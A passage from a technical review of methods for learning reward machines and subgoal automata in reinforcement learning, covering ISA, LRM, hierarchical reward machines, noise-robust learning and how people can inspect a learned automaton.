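For that case they propose *negative examples*, traces that could never occur and that the automaton must not accept. ILASP supports them, but ISA doesn't use any. Their example is the trace {g}, in which the agent reaches the goal without having done anything. That trace alone wouldn't be enough, because ILASP could learn the formula "office ∧ g", which rejects {g} but still omits coffee. A second negative example, {office, g}, would be needed to force the automaton to include an earlier step.

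Someone also has to know that these traces are impossible. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn a model of its environment and use it to judge which traces are feasible, but they leave this to future work. A person who knows the task can more simply make up traces and run them through the finished automaton by hand. For example, the Coffee automaton should not accept {office}, whether or not the agent could ever produce that trace.

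### Learning to predict instead

Other methods that look for the smallest automaton have the same weakness. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that JIRP, Xu and colleagues' 2020 method for learning reward machines, also minimises the number of states and learns only from traces the agent has produced. Gaon and Brafman (2020) tried an algorithm that can query traces the agent hasn't produced. The agent answers each query by trying to reproduce the trace. This helps to control overgeneralisation, but the agent may guess wrongly in large environments where it is unlikely to have seen a given trace.

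*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) instead presents LRM, a method for finding a reward machine that is good at predicting what the agent will observe next. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain this choice with an environment in which three rooms open onto a hallway and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the blue or the green room, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating it.

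One observable is that the agent has just eaten a cookie. A machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever this holds reproduces the rewards perfectly, but it doesn't keep track of whether there is a cookie or where it might be. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this machine "naive". It has the same defect as the automaton that contains only g.

LRM instead minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_t \log |N_{x_{i,t},\, \sigma_{i,t}}|,$$

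where $x_{i,t}$ is the state of the machine at step $t$ of trace $i$, $\sigma_{i,t}$ is the observation at that step, and $N_{x,\sigma}$ is the set of observations that have ever come next after $\sigma$ in state $x$. The fewer possibilities a state leaves open, the lower the sum.

When traces are compressed so that every observation differs from the one before, an agent in the hallway with no memory could next see the orange room, the blue room with or without a cookie, or the green room with or without one. These five possibilities contribute log 5, or about 1.61. If the machine's state records that the cookie is in the green room, only three possibilities remain, and the contribution falls to log 3, or about 1.10. The best machine for this environment has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

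In the example with g, the same objective would favour including coffee in the machine LRM learns. Whether g appears at the office depends on whether the agent already has coffee, so a machine that tracks coffee predicts better. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues agree that LRM avoids overgeneralisation for this reason.

LRM requires a person to set a maximum number of states. Its search starts from a random machine, repeatedly makes the single change that improves it most, and starts again from another random machine when it gets stuck. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried exact solvers, which did best on small sets of traces, but this search found better machines on large sets within a ten-minute limit. In practice, LRM may not find the best machine, whereas ISA guarantees the fewest states for a given κ.

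It can also be harder to tell what the task is from a predictive machine. The machine may track anything that helps predict observations, even if the task doesn't depend on it. Its edges list complete observations, so an edge labeled "coffee" applies only when coffee is the only observable that holds. In a subgoal automaton, observables omitted from an edge's formula don't affect whether the edge applies.

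### What the diagram leaves out

Many of the "not" conditions in a learned automaton only keep it deterministic, so even an automaton that classifies every trace correctly takes some care to read. A partial test for these conditions is to look for the negated observable on the other edges leaving the same state. If it appears there without the "not", the negation may only be making the edges mutually exclusive. If it doesn't, determinism can't explain the negation, and some trace must have required it, because ILASP returns a smallest set of rules.

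The diagram is also limited to the observables that people supplied, and Toro Icarte and colleagues make the same assumption for LRM. A missing observable sometimes causes an obvious failure. For instance, if the agent couldn't sense decorations, ILASP would find no automaton however many states ISA added. An observable like g causes no such failure, but ISA then learns a tidy automaton that is of little use to a reader.

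Finally, the automaton doesn't describe the policies that choose the agent's moves. In WaterWorld each policy is a neural network with four hidden layers of 64 units, and a correct automaton wouldn't make that network easier to understand. If the agent was trained with HRL, an observer could tell from a record of the chosen options that it was trying to satisfy, for example, "coffee ∧ ¬office" at a given moment. If it was trained with QRM, the observer would know how far the agent had got, but not which subgoal it was pursuing.

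Neither the 2020 conference paper nor the 2021 journal paper reports a test with human readers, and no later study appears to have tested whether people understand ISA's automata or can find mistakes in them.

### A checklist for inspecting a learned automaton

These checks are drawn from the findings above. They are not a published procedure, and nobody has tested them as one.

1. Find out which environments the traces came from, and look for sequences of events that never occurred in them, such as reaching the office without coffee.
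2. Make up traces that should fail, including impossible ones, and run them through the automaton by hand.
3. Go through the list of observables. Look for any that simply signals success, and ask whether an event that matters to the task is missing.
4. For each "not", check whether the same observable appears without it on another edge from the same state.
5. Ask whether the learner could use cycles and parallel edges, whether it compressed the traces, and how many runs timed out.
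6. Test the agent's behaviour separately, on environments it didn't train on. If it uses HRL, record which option it chooses at each stage.

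## Automata that call other automata, and later extensions

ILASP's learning time rises steeply as an automaton gains states, which makes long tasks hard to learn. But long tasks often contain shorter ones. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let one automaton call another, as a program calls a subroutine. The agent can then learn each part once and reuse it.

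They call the result a hierarchy of reward machines (HRM). Their reward machines have formulas on the edges and explicit accepting and rejecting states, so you can read each one like a subgoal automaton.

### How a call works

In their version of CraftWorld, the task BOOK requires the agent to make paper and leather in either order and then visit one last location. Making either material takes two visits. Write p for the location where paper starts, l for the one where leather starts, w for the one that finishes both materials, and b for the one that finishes the book. The hierarchy has three machines:

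| Machine | Edge | Machine it calls | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK | $u_0$ to $u_1$ | PAPER | ¬l |
| BOOK | $u_0$ to $u_2$ | LEATHER | none |
| BOOK | $u_1$ to $u_3$ | LEATHER | none |
| BOOK | $u_2$ to $u_3$ | PAPER | none |
| BOOK | $u_3$ to $u_A$ | none | b |
| PAPER | start to middle, middle to accept | none | p, then w |
| LEATHER | start to middle, middle to accept | none | l, then w |

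The condition on a calling edge is called its *context*. The first edge needs the context ¬l because observing both p and l would otherwise start two calls at once.

A call can start only when a single observation satisfies both the context and an edge leaving the first state of the machine being called. For instance, an empty square satisfies the context ¬l, but PAPER can't start until the agent observes p.

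While a called machine runs, a *call stack* records where to resume. Here is BOOK on the trace {p}, {w}, {l}, {w}, {b}:

| Observation | Position afterwards | Call stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | BOOK, $u_0$ | empty |
| {p} | PAPER, middle | return to BOOK at $u_1$ |
| {w} | BOOK, $u_1$ | empty |
| {l} | LEATHER, middle | return to BOOK at $u_3$ |
| {w} | BOOK, $u_3$ | empty |
| {b} | BOOK, $u_A$ | empty |

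When PAPER accepts, control returns to BOOK, but BOOK doesn't test its own edges against the same observation {w}, so each observation completes at most one subgoal.

### The definition

An HRM is a tuple $H = \langle \mathcal{M}, M_r, \mathcal{O} \rangle$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of machines, $M_r$ is the root machine for the whole task, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observables they share. In machine $M_i$, $\varphi_i(u, u', M_j)$ is the formula for moving from state $u$ to state $u'$ by calling $M_j$.

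The set also contains a *leaf* machine, $M_\top$, which has only an accepting state and returns control immediately. An ordinary edge such as "b" counts as a call to the leaf, so the same rules cover both kinds of edge. The leaf has height 0, and every other machine's height is one more than that of the tallest machine it calls. PAPER has height 1 and BOOK has height 2.

The agent's position is $\langle M_i, u, \Phi, \Gamma \rangle$: the current machine, its state, the context accumulated from calls in progress, and the call stack. To leave that position, an observation must satisfy the *exit condition*

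$$\xi_{i,u,\Phi} = \begin{cases} \Phi & \text{if } M_i \text{ is the leaf} \\ \bigvee_{v,j} \xi_{j,\,u_j^0,\,\Phi \wedge \varphi_i(u,v,M_j)} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the "or" runs over all edges leaving $u$, and $u_j^0$ is the first state of $M_j$. The definition follows each possible chain of calls down to the leaf, collecting conditions on the way. For BOOK at $u_0$, it gives (p ∧ ¬l) ∨ l. The context applies only to the first move inside the called machine, so the agent may observe l once PAPER has begun.

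No machine may call itself, even through other machines. A rejecting state in any machine fails the whole task.

### Hierarchies and flat machines

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every HRM has an equivalent flat machine, one that makes no calls but accepts and rejects the same traces. To build it, they replace each calling edge with a copy of the machine it calls. The edge's start and end states replace the copy's first and accepting states, and they conjoin the edge's context with the formulas on the copy's first edges.

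BOOK has 5 states, and PAPER and LEATHER have 3 each, for a total of 11. Flattening them keeps BOOK's 5 states and adds one middle state for each of its four calls, which makes 9. Two of the middle states lead to $u_3$ on the same formula, w, so they can merge, leaving 8.

The hierarchy is therefore larger in total for this task, but no single machine has more than 5 states, and other tasks can reuse its machines. MAP, for example, also calls PAPER.

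The total shrinks only when there is enough reuse. In the example that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use for their proof, each machine has three states in a row, and both of its edges call the machine one level down. At the bottom, the two edges are ordinary observables. With $h$ levels, the hierarchy has $3h$ states and the flat machine has $2^h + 1$:

| Levels | States in the hierarchy | States in the flat machine |
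|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 17 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,025 |

This shows that a flat machine can be exponentially larger than the hierarchy, but it isn't always. If each machine had only one edge, the flat machine would have two states at any height $h$, while the hierarchy would have $2h$. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a hierarchy saves space when the machines at one level make more calls than there are machines on the level below.

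### Options inside options

The agent trains with options, as in ISA's HRL method, but an option can now run inside another. A *formula option* chooses moves to satisfy a formula, for example by reaching w. A *call option* tries to bring a machine to its accepting state by choosing other options. At the start of BOOK, the agent might choose the call option for PAPER, which then chooses the formula option for p ∧ ¬l.

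Neural networks estimate the Q-values, with one network per formula for choosing moves and one per machine for choosing calls. PAPER and LEATHER therefore share the move network for the formula w.

The agent's observations determine the current machine, even if the agent had planned to follow a different one. Suppose the agent has chosen LEATHER but steps on p on the way. BOOK then calls PAPER, so the agent abandons the LEATHER option and continues with PAPER. If it finishes the paper, it learns from those steps as though it had originally chosen PAPER.

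Early in training, the lower options often fail, and learning from these failures would make the values of the options above them unstable, so the agent updates its call values only from options that achieved their goal. Even with perfect estimates, the agent could take a longer route overall, as in the earlier example with two coffee machines.

### Learning simple machines first

The learning method, LHRM, trains an agent on a set of tasks, each in several grids. A person gives each task a level, which is the height of its root machine. CraftWorld has 13 tasks, of which seven are at level 1 and the highest, CAKE, is at level 4. The agent starts with the level 1 tasks and moves up when its lowest average return across the tasks and grids so far passes a threshold.

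Within the levels it has reached, the agent practises more on the tasks it does badly. Each task gets a score of 1 minus its average return in its worst grid, and the agent picks tasks in proportion to their scores. If there are two tasks, with worst-grid averages of 0.9 and 0.5, their scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent picks the second five times out of six.

For each task, ILASP learns only the edges of the root machine, and can label them with calls to machines from lower levels. As in ISA, a counterexample triggers relearning, and the root gains a state when no smaller machine fits the examples.

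Unlike ISA, LHRM begins by collecting a set of goal traces for a task, then learns the first machine from the shortest of them. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues started it from a single goal trace instead, learning timed out in every CraftWorld setting.

The agent finds those goal traces by running randomly chosen options that it has already learned. In the hardest CraftWorld setting, an agent that explored with single moves needed 128 times as many episodes as one that ran options to collect the traces for MILKBUCKET, a level 2 task.

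### Where flat learning failed

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested LHRM in CraftWorld and WaterWorld. They ran each setting five times, with ten random environments per run and a two-hour limit on learning the machines. The CraftWorld grids were either open 7 by 7 squares or 13 by 13 squares divided into four rooms, with or without lava that the agent had to avoid. Learning the machines for all the tasks took 1,010 to 1,623 seconds on average in CraftWorld and 35 to 67 seconds in WaterWorld.

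They then compared hierarchies with flat machines, using the open grid without lava. The baselines were JIRP, LRM and DeepSynth, a 2021 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues that, like LRM, looks for machines that predict the next observation. For MILKBUCKET, the average learning times were:

| Method | Kind of machine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LHRM | hierarchy | 1.5 s |
| LHRM | flat | 3.2 s |
| JIRP | flat | 17.1 s |
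| DeepSynth | flat | 325.6 s |
| LRM | flat | 347.5 s |

The smallest flat machine for this task has 4 states and 3 edges. DeepSynth's machines averaged 13.4 states and 93.2 edges, and little of their structure reflects the task. In these environments the agent can observe almost anything at any time, so a machine built to predict observations fits coincidences in the traces.

For BOOK, BOOKQUILL and CAKE, LHRM learned a hierarchy in a few minutes at most, but learning an informative flat machine was infeasible. BOOK's flat machine needs only eight states, so exponential growth doesn't explain that failure. Learning an eight-state automaton had already been difficult for ISA in 2021. The hierarchical learner had an easier problem, partly because a person had already chosen PAPER and LEATHER as tasks worth learning.

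In WaterWorld, the flat learners timed out on two tasks that combine colour sequences, while LHRM needed a few seconds for each hierarchy. JIRP, LRM and DeepSynth have an extra difficulty there because they label each edge with a complete set of observables. With six colours, 32 sets contain red, so "red, then green" takes 64 edges instead of 2.

A separate experiment gave agents handcrafted machines to test only how well they learned to act. Agents with a hierarchy learned BOOKQUILL and CAKE faster than agents with the smallest equivalent flat machine, but there was little difference on MILKBUCKET. The hierarchy also helped less where rewards were easy to find.

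A larger library of machines slows ILASP down, because every machine is another possible label for an edge. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let ILASP use only the machines each task needed, learning was five to seven times faster in CraftWorld. Choosing those machines automatically remains future work.

LHRM still needs a person to supply the observables, the labelling function, the tasks and their levels, and the limit on parallel edges. The agent has to complete each task at least once before it can learn a machine for that task. Dead ends must be the same across tasks, so lava can't be fatal in one task and harmless in another. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest that future agents could form observables from raw data and propose their own tasks. They also acknowledge that methods like theirs can overgeneralise.

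### Reading a hierarchy

BOOK's root reads almost like the sentence "make paper and leather in either order, then go to b." In the flat version, a reader would have to notice that p followed by w means making paper, and that this pattern occurs on two different paths. The root is easier to read largely because the machines have names, which the person who listed the tasks supplied.

The stack of running options also describes the agent's behaviour in more detail than a single option could. For example, it might show that the agent is making a book, is making leather for it, and is heading for w.

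The reader has to follow the calls, though, because BOOK doesn't show what PAPER requires, and a rejecting state inside PAPER would fail the book too. If PAPER had overgeneralised and omitted p, BOOK and MAP would both call a faulty machine, even if their own diagrams looked right. But checking PAPER thoroughly also checks part of BOOK and MAP.

### When the labels are noisy

ISA and LHRM assume the labelling function makes no mistakes. If a sensor reports coffee that isn't there, ISA stores the false trace and requires every later automaton to fit it. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parac, Nodari, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco, Cerutti and Russo, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns a reward machine from uncertain labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended Prob-IRM to continuous environments.

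Prob-IRM treats a sensor reading as evidence. Suppose 2 of OfficeWorld's 108 squares have coffee, and the sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time whether or not coffee is there. When it reports coffee, the probability that there really is coffee is

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

Coffee is rare, so even a good sensor produces many false alarms. The agent then assigns a probability of about 0.65 to having moved to $u_1$ and 0.35 to still being in $u_0$. Its policy takes these probabilities as input instead of a single automaton state.

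To learn the machine, Prob-IRM samples ten possible versions of each uncertain trace. Each distinct version becomes an example with a penalty, which is larger the more often the version is sampled. ILASP minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties for the examples they don't fit, so it can ignore a trace that looks like a sensor error.

Because a single contradictory trace no longer proves the machine wrong, Prob-IRM checks how much probability the machine assigned to the way each episode actually ended, and relearns the machine when the average error is too high. It keeps the old machine unless the new one scores better.

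Parac and colleagues tested agents on three OfficeWorld and three WaterWorld tasks. In most tests, only the sensor for the first event the task required was noisy. They compared sensors whose detections were right 100%, 90% and 80% of the time. Prob-IRM generally matched agents with a handcrafted machine, though it took longer to converge and did worse on VisitABCD at 80%. ISA's performance fell substantially with noise, and on VisitABCD it converged only with perfect sensors. An agent that used a recurrent neural network for memory instead of a machine failed all three OfficeWorld tasks even with perfect sensors.

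Longer tasks are still hard because the chance of an error-free goal trace falls exponentially with length. With all sensors at 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and did far worse at five.

On Coffee with several noisy sensors, the learned machine outperformed the handcrafted one. False detections could gradually add up until an agent with the handcrafted machine treated the task as finished, which ended the episode early. The learned machine made this less likely. The best-performing machine therefore isn't necessarily the plainest description of the task, since its structure may partly compensate for bad sensors.

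Prob-IRM also gives up the guarantee that the machine fits every trace. Parac and colleagues illustrate this with a task that the agent can complete by visiting either A or B. If adding a second edge carries a penalty of 6 and ignoring the B traces carries a penalty of 5, ILASP leaves B out. A missing edge may therefore mean only that the evidence for it was too weak. As the agent collects more traces, the machine can alternate between accepting only A and accepting only B. Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice, because each switch eventually takes exponentially more traces.

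The method still assumes that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended. It can also overgeneralise in the same way as ISA, although Parac and colleagues note that sensor errors could accidentally help by breaking up a fixed order of events.

### Formulas about objects, and teams of agents

The formulas so far are propositional, so they can mention only events that someone has named individually. An automaton that requires a visit to every coffee machine needs a separate observable for each one, and a floor with an extra coffee machine needs a different automaton. In *FORM* (2025), Ardon, Furelos-Blanco, Parac and Russo replace these formulas with first-order logic, which has variables and can express "every" and "some". One formula can then cover any number of objects, which makes the automata more expressive and easier to transfer between tasks. Parac and colleagues point out that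 the method still relies on error-free labels.

Reward machines can also coordinate several agents. Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, encode a team's task in one machine and split it into a smaller machine for each agent. They give automatically checkable conditions under which the team completes its task if every agent completes its part. Each agent then trains on its own part, seeing only its local state and a simplified representation of its teammates. In three grid-like settings, this method found a successful team policy about ten times faster than training all the agents as one.

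In a 2023 workshop paper, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo again used inductive logic programming to learn the machines for cooperative tasks. Their method also assumes that the labels contain no errors.

### Machines as instructions

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) use ATLAS to generate tasks together with the levels in which an agent practises them. The agent receives each task as a reward machine, so it doesn't have to learn the machine. Random pairs of tasks and levels are often impossible to solve, for instance because the task requires an object that the level doesn't contain. ATLAS can modify a task's structure directly because the task is an explicit machine. Agents reached good policies sooner when ATLAS modified both tasks and levels in this way.

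### Who chooses the observables

In both LHRM and Prob-IRM, a person chooses the list of observables. Some researchers have started to automate the labelling function, which detects these observables. Parac and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Verginis and colleagues that improves its estimate of the labelling function while it learns a reward machine. They also cite Umili and colleagues (2024), who learn the labelling function through interaction with the environment. Parac and colleagues call combining such learning with their own method a key direction for future work.

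The diagram would stay as readable as before if an agent learned to detect "coffee" more reliably. If the agent invented its own observables, someone would have to work out what each one meant before they could read the diagram.
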